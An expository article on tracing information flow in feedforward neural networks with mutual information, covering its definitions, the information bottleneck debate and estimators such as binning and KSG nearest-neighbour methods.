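# Tracing Information Flow Through Feedforward Neural Networks with Mutual Information Between Neurons

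## Feedforward networks, mutual information and three meanings of information flow

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function made up of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers with no loops. The first layer takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later neuron computes one number from the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the network's answer, such as one score per category. Anyone with access to the network can write down every operation and still be unable to explain how it arrives at an answer, because each answer depends on thousands or millions of operations. One approach to this problem is to measure how strongly one neuron's output depends on another's, using a quantity from information theory called mutual information, and to redraw the network as a map of those dependences.

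If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the outputs of one layer, neuron $k$ in the next layer outputs

$$t_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j + b_k\Big).$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ sets how much neuron $j$ counts for neuron $k$, and the bias $b_k$ shifts the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers fit a set of examples. The result $t_k$ is the neuron's activation, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a fixed curve without which any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula. Three choices are common:

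- ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive totals through and turns negative ones into zero
- the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1
- tanh, $(e^z - e^{-z})/(e^z + e^{-z})$, which does the same for the range from −1 to 1

Sigmoid and tanh always give different outputs for different totals, but ReLU outputs zero for every negative total. A ReLU neuron whose total is negative for every example in a dataset therefore outputs zero for all of them.

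A trained feedforward network can be deterministic, meaning the same image always gives the same activations. But if we pick one of 1,000 images at random, a neuron's activation becomes a random variable, whose distribution is the spread of values it takes over those images. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) use this setup in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They fix the weights and draw the input from a probability distribution, which determines the distribution of activations in every layer. An information value therefore depends on both the network and the inputs, and the same weights can give quite different values on other data.

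### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory starts from surprise. As Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, explains, the surprise of an outcome with probability $P(x)$ is $\log(1/P(x))$, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat.

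| Coin | Probability of heads | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Biased | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |
| Two-headed | 1 | 0 bits |

Varley also interprets entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value. Entropy equals that number for a fair coin, but in general it is a lower bound. A fair die has 2.585 bits of entropy, for example, but finding out a single roll takes 2.67 questions on average, even with the best strategy. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a high-entropy neuron's activation is hard to guess, but it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about other variables.

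For that, take two variables. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\Big[\log P(x,y) - \log\big(P(x)\,P(y)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose $X$ is the result of a fair coin flip and $Y$ is a sensor's reading of it, which is correct 90% of the time. The last column below gives the difference in square brackets, called the pointwise mutual information.

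| Coin $X$ | Record $Y$ | Probability | Probability if independent | Pointwise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.848 bits |
| Heads | Tails | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.322 bits |
| Tails | Heads | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.322 bits |
| Tails | Tails | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.848 bits |

Weighting each row by its probability and adding the results gives 0.531 bits. The other formula gives the same value, since the coin starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and 0.469 bits remain after observing the record. A single row can be negative, when the record makes the coin's actual value seem less likely, but the average is never negative and is zero only if the two variables are independent.

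Mutual information is symmetric. The record has as much information about the coin as the coin has about the record, so the value alone does not show which way information flows. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a neuron stuck at zero has no mutual information with anything.

The correlation coefficient, a more familiar measure of dependence, measures only linear relations. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes mutual information as a general correlation function that covers both linear and nonlinear relations. For example, suppose one neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a later neuron outputs the absolute value of the first (two ReLU neurons in between are enough to compute it). Their correlation is zero, because the later neuron has the same output at −1 and 1. Their mutual information is 0.918 bits, which is all the entropy the later neuron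 has. Mutual information also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of scale, as Goldfeld and colleagues point out, so stretching a neuron's output does not affect it. Unlike correlation, however, it does not show whether one activation rises or falls with another.

### More than two variables

The chain rule, $H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$, splits the uncertainty about a pair into the uncertainty about $X$ and the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $X$ is known. In each row of the next table, each coin is fair on its own.

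| Second coin $Y$ | $H(X)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $H(X,Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from $X$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Copy of $X$, right nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 1.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Exact copy of $X$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Conditional mutual information is what two variables still reveal about each other once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z).$$

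Knowing the third variable can lower the value or raise it.

| Set-up | $I(X;Y)$ | $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Y$ are separate records of a fair coin $Z$, each right nine times in ten | 0.320 bits | 0 bits |
| $X$ and $Y$ are separate fair coins, and $Z$ registers whether they differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Varley calls the situation in the upper row a common driver. The two records do not affect each other, but they agree more often than chance because both depend on the same coin, so anyone mapping the system pair by pair would draw a link that does not exist. This happens constantly with neurons, since whole layers depend on the same pixels. In the lower row, seeing only one coin provides no information about whether the two differ, but seeing both is enough to tell.

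Mutual information also has a chain rule, $I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z \mid X)$. For the two separate coins, it gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit. This is an example of synergy, which is information available only from several variables together. Redundancy is information that several variables each carry. According to Varley, a pairwise analysis tends to overestimate interactions where there is redundancy and underestimate them where there is synergy. Any graph that gives each pair of neurons a single number has this problem.

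The last rule is the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, which means that further processing cannot add information about $X$. For example, let $Y$ be the faulty record of a fair coin $X$, and let $Z$ be a copy of that record made with the same error rate.

| Pair | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Coin $X$ and record $Y$ | 90% | 0.531 bits |
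| Record $Y$ and copy $Z$ | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Coin $X$ and copy $Z$ | 82% | 0.320 bits |

The layers of a feedforward network form such a chain, since each layer depends on the input only through the layer before. A whole layer can therefore never have more information about the input than the layer before it. The inequality does not rank single neurons in this way. For example, if a small network receives two independent fair coin flips and computes whether they differ, each input neuron alone has zero information about the answer, while the output neuron has one bit. This is consistent with the inequality because the two inputs together also have that bit. Information therefore cannot be followed from neuron to neuron like water through pipes, because a neuron can have more information than the total of what the neurons feeding it have individually.

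### What "information flow" can mean

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) identify two dominant uses of "information flow" in neuroscience. In one, the experimenter chooses a variable of interest, the message, and follows where information about it goes. In the other, one brain area "drives" another, regardless of what passes between them. Researchers can support a claim of driving by recording both areas and computing a statistical dependence, or by changing the activity of one and observing the other. The two methods can give different results, so it is safer to distinguish three meanings: dependence between two units, information about a message in a unit, and causal influence of one unit on another.

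A toy network shows how the three meanings differ. Its inputs are two independent fair coin flips, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, and the message is $A$. Hidden neurons 1 and 2 both copy $A$, and hidden neuron 3 copies $B$. The output neuron sums neurons 1, 2 and 3 with weights 1, 0 and 2, so it takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often.

| Hidden neuron | Mutual information with the output | Mutual information with the message | Effect of setting the neuron to zero |
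|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Output changes for half the inputs |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| 3 | 1 bit | 0 bits | Output changes for half the inputs |

The three neurons are identical when measured by dependence. Measuring information about $A$ excludes neuron 3, and testing by intervention excludes neuron 2.

Dependence is the easiest of these to obtain because it requires only recorded activations. Goldfeld and colleagues use "information flow" in this sense, to mean the mutual information between the input and an entire layer. Neural Information Flow, a method that turns a network into a graph, applies the idea to pairs of neurons.

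Following a message also requires only recordings and a choice of which message to follow. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on how people recognise hand-held tools. If recognition draws on knowledge of how to handle a tool, information about the tool's identity should pass from the visual cortex to the motor cortex before it reaches the area that recognises objects. If not, it should reach the motor cortex last. A general measure of how strongly the areas interact would not settle which route this information takes, and it can even mislead. Granger causality, for example, scores how much the past of one signal improves predictions of another. The same researchers had earlier shown that in certain networks with feedback, the stronger Granger influence runs opposite to the direction in which the message travels. This problem does not arise in feedforward networks,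 but a score that does not specify a message still cannot show what an influence is about. Their own definition, M-information flow, specifies the message. The simplest version in artificial networks examines one neuron at a time. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) computes the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a yes/no label for a concept, then scores the neuron by how few others have mutual information as high.

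Influence is harder to measure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend information measures for quantifying what a network encodes, but add that these do not directly establish causal mechanisms. To test whether a component is necessary for some behaviour, they turn to ablation, which means removing the component and measuring the effect. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander and Alaoui (2026) analyse how hidden neurons drive the output instead of how active they are. They report finding causal processes in image classifiers that activations alone could not reveal. Information theory also has a measure of influence, effective information, which is calculated by replacing a layer's activations with uniform random values and measuring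 what reaches the next layer.

Methods for tracing information through a network differ mainly in which of these three things they measure. Their mathematics differs much less, since nearly all of them use the quantities defined above.

In *NIF*, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) posed the question behind the neuron-level work, which is how much information passes from the input features to each intermediate neuron. They argued that existing techniques could show which features were responsible for a prediction but not what happened between the features and the prediction, and that these techniques tended to ignore that a feedforward network is a graph. They therefore measured dependence between neurons in consecutive layers. They also believed that a good enough account of this flow would automatically reveal how a model makes its decisions. Neuron 2 in the toy network is a reason to doubt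 this, because it shares a full bit of information with the output but has no part in producing it.

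## What mutual information measures inside a deterministic network

The toy network of two coin flips had activations that took only a few values, so every entry in its table was finite and easy to read. In most networks, activations are real numbers. The mutual information between two neurons then depends heavily on the activity of the other neurons in the layer, and the mutual information between the input and a whole layer is usually infinite or a constant unrelated to training. The curves in the literature that are finite and change during training mostly come from rounding or noise, and researchers have argued for years about what they show.

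### A neuron with two inputs

Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of two others, $Y = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, with no activation function for now, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For continuous variables, differential entropy $h$ replaces entropy, with an integral in place of the sum. It can be negative, but mutual information is still the difference between two differential entropies. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has $h = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$.

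The variance of $Y$ is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Once we know $X_1$, only the term $w_2X_2$ remains uncertain, and its variance is $w_2^2$. Subtracting gives

$$I(X_1;Y) = h(Y) - h(Y \mid X_1) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{w_2^2} = \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{w_1^2}{w_2^2}\Big).$$

With weights 2 and 1, $X_1$ shares 1.16 bits with $Y$ and $X_2$ shares 0.16 bits. Communications engineers use the same formula for a signal sent over a noisy channel. This network has no noise, but $X_2$ acts as noise when inferring $X_1$ from $Y$.

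The value for one connection therefore depends on the other connection. In every row below, $w_1$ is 2, so raising $X_1$ by 1 always raises $Y$ by 2.

| $w_2$ | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.32 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 10 | 0.03 bits | 2.35 bits |

Mutual information depends only on the ratio of the weights, so multiplying both by ten does not change it. The values are small in wide layers. A neuron that adds 100 independent inputs with equal weights has 0.007 bits of mutual information with each input, which sums to 0.73 bits, even though the inputs together completely determine its output. Applying tanh or a sigmoid to the sum does not change these values, but applying ReLU lowers them.

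Correlated inputs reintroduce the common-driver problem. Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits. If $w_2 = 0$, no signal passes from $X_2$ to $Y$, but if the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, $X_2$ still shares 1.20 bits with $Y$. That is slightly more than $X_1$ shared with $Y$ in the first example, where $X_1$ supplied four fifths of the variance of $Y$.

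The opposite error, zero mutual information despite a direct effect, is also possible. With weights 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.5, the covariance of $X_1$ and $Y$ is $1 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the mutual information between $X_1$ and $Y$ is zero. Yet raising $X_1$ by 1 while holding $X_2$ fixed raises $Y$ by 1. Neurons in a trained layer are seldom independent, so a graph of pairwise mutual information can contain both kinds of error.

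### Infinite and constant values

The two inputs together determine $Y$ exactly, so the information they share with it, $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, equals the total uncertainty in $Y$. For a continuous variable this is infinite, because if we round $Y$ to finer and finer steps, the entropy of the rounded value grows without limit. The figures are for weights 2 and 1 with independent inputs.

| Step size | Entropy of the rounded $Y$ |
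|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.53 bits |
| 0.01 | 9.85 bits |
| 0.001 | 13.17 bits |

Each extra decimal place adds 3.32 bits, and there is no last decimal place.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that this also happens in whole networks. If the input has a continuous distribution, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights (the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights). The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative totals instead of zeroing them. The mutual information can be infinite even when deeper layers have fewer neurons because, as Goldfeld and colleagues note, a deterministic network can store information about its input in arbitrarily fine variations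 of its activations.

ReLU networks are exceptions to the theorem only in some cases. Amjad and Geiger give the example of two ReLU neurons whose difference, $\max(0,x-a) - \max(0,x-a-b)$, is zero up to $a$, rises until $a+b$ and is constant after that. Suppose the inputs come from two separate intervals. If the rise lies entirely in the gap between them, the output takes only two values, so its mutual information with the input is at most one bit. If the biases shift so that the rise overlaps one of the intervals, the mutual information becomes infinite.

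In practice researchers have a dataset and not a continuous distribution. Drawing one of $N$ distinct recorded inputs at random gives an input entropy of $\log N$, which is at least finite. But two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations in a tanh or sigmoid layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) = H(X) = \log N$$

for every layer $T$, before, during and after training. With 4,096 inputs this is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, and with 10,000 images it is 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats.

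This problem also affects pairs of neurons. If someone records 1,000 values of $X_1$ and $Y$ from the first example and treats every distinct number as its own category, the estimate is $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, while the true value is 1.16 bits. Any usable estimate has to treat nearby activations as alike, and the result depends partly on how it does so.

A ReLU neuron discards information by mapping every negative total to zero. If its total is negative for half of 4,096 inputs and different for each of the others, its activation has 6.5 bits of entropy instead of 12. A layer discards much less, because inputs that one neuron maps to zero can still be distinguished by others. If each of ten such neurons outputs zero on an unrelated half of the inputs, all ten output zero for only about four inputs, and the layer loses around 0.002 bits.

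Even a finite value would leave out much of what matters about a layer, because mutual information does not change under one-to-one relabelling of activations. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks with identical information about both input and label. A single threshold at one half separates the two classes in the first network, but not in the second, where the classes alternate along the line. The first would be far easier for a later layer to use, since that layer can only apply a fixed activation function to weighted sums.

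### Binning, noise and clusters

Estimates of mutual information that change during training usually come from binning, which divides the range of activations into intervals and records only which interval each activation falls into. Goldfeld and colleagues applied binning to a small tanh network that sorts all 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits into two classes. With wide bins, the estimated information between the input and each layer changed during training. This change was estimation error, because the true value was constant. As they narrowed the bins, the estimates converged to the entropy of the data, about 8.3 nats.

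But the error follows a pattern. Geiger's (2020) review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, uses a hypothetical layer that receives 512 inputs, split evenly among four classes, and maps each class to its own tight cluster of activations.

| Size of the bins | Estimated information about the input | Estimated information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wider than the gaps between clusters | Near 0 | Near 0 |
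| One bin per cluster | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Finer than the gaps between single points | About 9 bits | 2 bits |

The network is the same in all three rows. Halving every activation has the same effect on the binned value as doubling the bin width, although such rescaling does not change the true mutual information. The binned value therefore measures a geometric property, how widely the activations spread relative to the bins. Geiger shows that estimates made by adding noise to the recorded activations depend on the amount of noise in the same way that binned values depend on bin width.

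Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a true mutual information that still depended on the weights, so they added noise inside the network. Each hidden neuron outputs its usual value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$, and the next layer receives the noisy value. The noise masks very fine differences between activations. In the two-input example, setting $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the joint value from infinity to 4.48 bits, while the value for $X_1$ alone falls only from 1.161 to 1.155 bits.

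To test whether a noisy network is a fair stand-in for an ordinary one, the researchers trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. They ran each setting from eight random starts and counted errors on the validation images.

| Noise $\beta$ | Errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 ± 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
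| 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

With little noise, the hidden layers also resembled those of the noiseless network. So the substitution seems reasonable for noise up to about 0.1, at least on this task.

A single noisy tanh neuron shows why the information then rises and falls. Goldfeld and colleagues gave it four possible inputs: −3, −1 and 1 from one class, and 3 from the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same output, which carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises toward 2 bits, the value for four fully distinguishable inputs. Further growth pushes the outputs for the three same-class inputs toward the lower limit of tanh, where they merge one after another. Once all three have merged, the information is down to 0.81 bits, because the output now distinguishes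 little more than the two classes. With more noise, the three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises.

The noisy version of the 12-bit network, with $\beta$ at 0.005, showed the same pattern. Information in the fifth layer grew until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) as the activations spread out. It fell from around epoch 80, as inputs of the same class clustered in the corners of the activation space. Adding a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal kept most neurons away from the limits of tanh, and removed both the clusters and the fall. The network with this penalty was also slightly more accurate, at 98% against 97%. With ReLU, information hardly fell, because other activations moving in the positive direction offset those that clustered at zero.

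For deterministic networks, the researchers concluded that earlier studies had been measuring this clustering through their bins, and they recommended binned entropy for measuring it. This measure has limits in wide layers. In the MNIST network, it stayed close to its maximum of 9.21 nats in every layer and epoch, even with only two bins per neuron, because a wide layer has far more possible bin patterns than there are images. The binned entropy of most single neurons in the third layer, however, fell gradually over 128 epochs.

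### The information bottleneck dispute

These curves attracted so much attention because of a theory about why deep learning works. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to judge each layer $T$ by its information about the input $X$ and about the correct label $C$. The information bottleneck is a trade-off between the two. The best layer minimises

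$$I(X;T) - \lambda\, I(T;C),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much label information is worth compared with brevity. A good layer in this sense keeps what the label requires and forgets the rest of the image.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted the two quantities against each other during training, in what they called the information plane. They used the 12-bit tanh network, with 30 bins per neuron. They reported that the network first reduces its error and then enters a slow compression phase, in which information about the input falls while the weights drift almost at random. They linked this compression to generalisation, the ability to handle inputs that were not in the training data.

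Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount what followed. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh, using 100 bins that ran up to the largest activation seen in any epoch, and the compression phase disappeared. They argued that the earlier compression had come from tanh neurons saturating near −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded in the public review forum that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that compressed. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression. Noshad and colleagues then tested the disputed ReLU example with another estimator and saw both phases.

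Some of this disagreement comes from how activations are binned. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the largest activations in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the same bins are used throughout, almost all the activations in some layers fall into the lowest bin. They set the bins separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. The changes in mutual information mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 starts, so an averaged plot can hide compression in individual networks.

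When Geiger surveyed 20 lines of work in 2020, six had found compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results. Given how much the bins matter, this tally can't settle whether networks compress, but it is better evidence that the studies were measuring different things. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

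### Networks with exact values

One way to avoid binning is to study a network that rounds its own activations. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each neuron could output only 256 values, so the rounding was part of the computation rather than the measurement. They trained the 12-bit network 50 times with each activation function.

With tanh, information about the input fell in the output layer and the last hidden layer, and stayed nearly constant in the earlier ones. With ReLU, it fell only in the output layer. These results partly support both sides of the dispute, because the original compression was not purely an artefact of binning but does depend on the activation function. The experiment also showed that binning can fail badly. With 30 bins and an ordinary ReLU network, the estimated information about the label was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, which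 violates the data processing inequality.

The results on handwritten digits are less encouraging for the method. A ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases, but it reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but mutual information stayed at its maximum in almost every layer throughout training, so the measure detected almost no information loss in them, even with 256 levels per neuron.

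Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, dispute that these estimates are reliable. A layer of eight neurons with 256 levels each has about 10<sup>19</sup> possible states, and they put the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate at around 10<sup>35</sup>. This is a strong objection to the digit results, because the images are a small sample of possible handwriting. It is much weaker for the 12-bit task, where the 4,096 strings are all the possible inputs.

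Their own solution was to use two values per neuron and measure only very small layers. With 10,000 images, they consider layers of up to ten binary neurons safe. In larger layers, sampling bias dominates and the estimate levels off at $\log_2 N$, whatever the true value. Within these limits, they trained 375 networks on four datasets. Compression was common, and in a large majority of experiments the final value was at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on digits, the last hidden layer ended only slightly above $\log_2 10$ bits, which suggests that its outputs had collapsed to roughly one pattern per digit.

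Information about the input was not consistently related to generalisation. Across architectures and layers, its rank correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, with both positive and negative values on the same digit dataset. Nothnagel and Geiger explain that a layer can lose information by dropping either irrelevant detail or detail the task needs, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two. This explanation seems right for many cases.

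Mutual information may also have a more practical use in finding layers that only recode their input. Late in training, the information in the last hidden layer of one of their networks rose until it nearly matched that of the layer before. Since each layer computes its activations from the previous one, equal entropies mean that the last layer only recodes the patterns it receives, one for one. The researchers call such a layer obsolete, though they had not inspected the activations to confirm it. Equal entropies alone don't justify deleting the layer, because the output weights fit the recoded patterns and a one-to-one recoding can still make the classes easier to separate.

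### Whole-layer measurement in 2025 and 2026

The two-phase account still has supporters. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that information rises and then falls in two much larger image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet10, trained for 1,000 epochs on small colour photographs. Its information plane uses information about the previous layer's output instead of the original image, which is closer to the layer-by-layer dependence that Neural Information Flow is meant to measure. But a deterministic layer is a function of the layer before, so any finite value for continuous activations again depends on the estimator.

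Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, a theoretical article about ordinary feedforward networks, divides the information in the input along two lines: whether it is relevant to the label, and whether a layer keeps or removes it. For the 12-bit task, the input has 12 bits of entropy. The two classes are equally common and the input determines the class, so 1 of those bits is relevant and 11 are not. Armano's four extreme cases then look like this:

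| What the layer does | Irrelevant bits kept | Relevant bits kept | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything on | 11 | 1 | Rote learning |
| Keeps only what the label needs | 0 | 1 | Best possible prediction |
| Removes everything | 0 | 0 | The same answer every time |
| Keeps only the irrelevant part | 11 | 0 | Random answers |

These cases help explain why total information about the input predicts so little, since the second and third both count as extreme compression but only one of them can classify anything. Armano also argues that fitting and compression happen together, not in sequence, and that weight updates cause the fitting while the decreasing width of the layers causes the compression. The claim about width is doubtful, because without rounding a single tanh neuron can keep all 12 bits, so width alone removes nothing. Armano assumes that all variables are binned,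 but then the bin size determines how much information a narrow layer appears to remove. The article has no experiments, although Armano mentions that some are under way.

A third group has stopped trying to estimate mutual information in large networks. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) instead measure how well a linear decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output. They took nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sampled the small patches that each layer's filters read. They then recorded the share of the patches' variance that the fitted decoder recovered on unseen images, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

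In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel. A better predictor than depth was the number of independent directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the number of outputs the layer has for each patch. The higher this ratio, the less the decoder recovered. Training did not generally help preserve the input. Of 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, 10 allowed less recovery with trained weights than with random ones, on average over layers.

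Recoverability is finite, and it scales to networks where the estimators above fail. But it is a different quantity from mutual information, and the two can give different rankings of how much each layer keeps. For example, suppose an input has one direction with variance 100 and two with variance 1, and the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance 0.01.

| What the layer passes on | Mutual information with the input | Variance recovered |
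|---|---|---|
| The one large direction | 6.64 bits | 98% |
| The two small directions | 6.66 bits | 2% |

Every direction that stands out from the noise adds to the mutual information, however little it contributes to the picture, so filters with less mutual information can allow better reconstruction. Spiridonov and colleagues found this when they modelled the inputs of four layers of ResNet18 as Gaussian. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters had less mutual information with their input than random filters did (206 bits against 261 in one layer at the lowest noise level). In two of those three layers, the trained filters still allowed better reconstruction when the noise was low.

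## Estimating mutual information from recorded activations

Recording two neurons over 1,000 images gives 1,000 pairs of numbers. Their mutual information depends on the distribution that produced those pairs. Researchers can't observe that distribution, so they need an estimator, a procedure that calculates an approximate value from samples. Several estimators work well for two neurons, but they are much less reliable for whole layers, even when the true value is finite. The neuron that computes $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ is useful for testing an estimator because we know that $X_1$ and $Y$ share 1.16 bits, or 0.80 nats.

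### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator is binning. Suppose $n_{ij}$ of the $N$ samples fall into interval $i$ of the first neuron and interval $j$ of the second, while $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the totals for each interval. The estimate is then

$$\hat I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j}.$$

If we split both $X_1$ and $Y$ at zero and record 1,000 samples, the average counts are:

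| | $Y$ negative | $Y$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ negative | 426 | 74 |
| $X_1$ positive | 74 | 426 |

These counts give 0.40 bits, about a third of the true value. The rest of the information is in how far each activation is from zero, which two bins don't record.

Finer bins preserve more of the mutual information but increase the error from replacing probabilities with observed frequencies. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, distinguish this error from the one caused by binning continuous values. It usually pushes the estimate up, because some pairs of bins get more than their share of samples by chance and the formula treats this as dependence. For two independent neurons with $B_1$ and $B_2$ bins and $N$ samples, the average estimate is roughly $(B_1-1)(B_2-1)/(2N)$ nats, although the true value is zero.

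| Bins per neuron | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 10 | 0.04 nats | 0.004 nats |
| 30 | 0.42 nats | 0.04 nats |

With 30 bins per neuron and 1,000 samples, two unrelated neurons appear to share 0.42 nats, more than half of what $X_1$ and $Y$ actually share. The approximation is slightly low because the 900 cells average only about one sample each, and an exact calculation for equally filled bins gives 0.49 nats.

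The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this expected bias, which works if most cells hold several samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests what happens when they don't. It estimates the mutual information between the label and the on/off patterns of ReLU neurons, with each pattern as a cell. It uses occupancy, the number of cells that contain data divided by the number of samples, as a warning sign. Below an occupancy of 0.05, four standard corrections changed the estimate by 0.03 to 0.11 bits on average. Above 0.9, where nearly every sample is alone in its cell, Miller–Madow subtracted 5.4 bits and produced negative values. The other three corrections subtracted less than 0.07 bits on average, and the estimate stayed close to the entropy of the labels regardless of what the network had learned. The 30-by-30 example has an occupancy of about 0.6, so more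 data or fewer bins would help it more than a correction.

EDGE replaces the grid with hashing. Noshad and colleagues used it to find two phases in the disputed ReLU network. It assigns activations to a limited number of buckets, usually putting nearby values in the same one. It then counts how often buckets of the two variables occur together and combines the results for several bucket widths so that their errors partly cancel. Its running time grows linearly with the number of samples. Geiger classes EDGE as binning with hashing, so bin width still matters.

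### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoided bins altogether with a method from 2004 that now goes by their initials, KSG. It adapts its resolution to the data:

1. Plot each sample as a point, with one neuron's activation on each axis.
2. Find the distance $d$ from each point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps as the distance.
3. Count the other points that lie less than $d$ away horizontally, at any height. Call this number $n_x$, and let $n_y$ be the same count for the vertical direction.
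4. Average over all points:

$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle.$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for small counts. For example, one point among 1,000 might have $k=3$, $n_x = 19$ and $n_y = 24$. If the neurons were independent, the square around this point would contain about $20 \times 25/1000 = 0.5$ points, but it contains about three. This ratio of six corresponds to a pointwise mutual information of around $\ln 6 = 1.8$ nats, and the digamma version gives 1.66.

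KSG has a big advantage over counting when the variables are independent. Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in this case for any of the distributions they tried, and stated this as a conjecture. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows.

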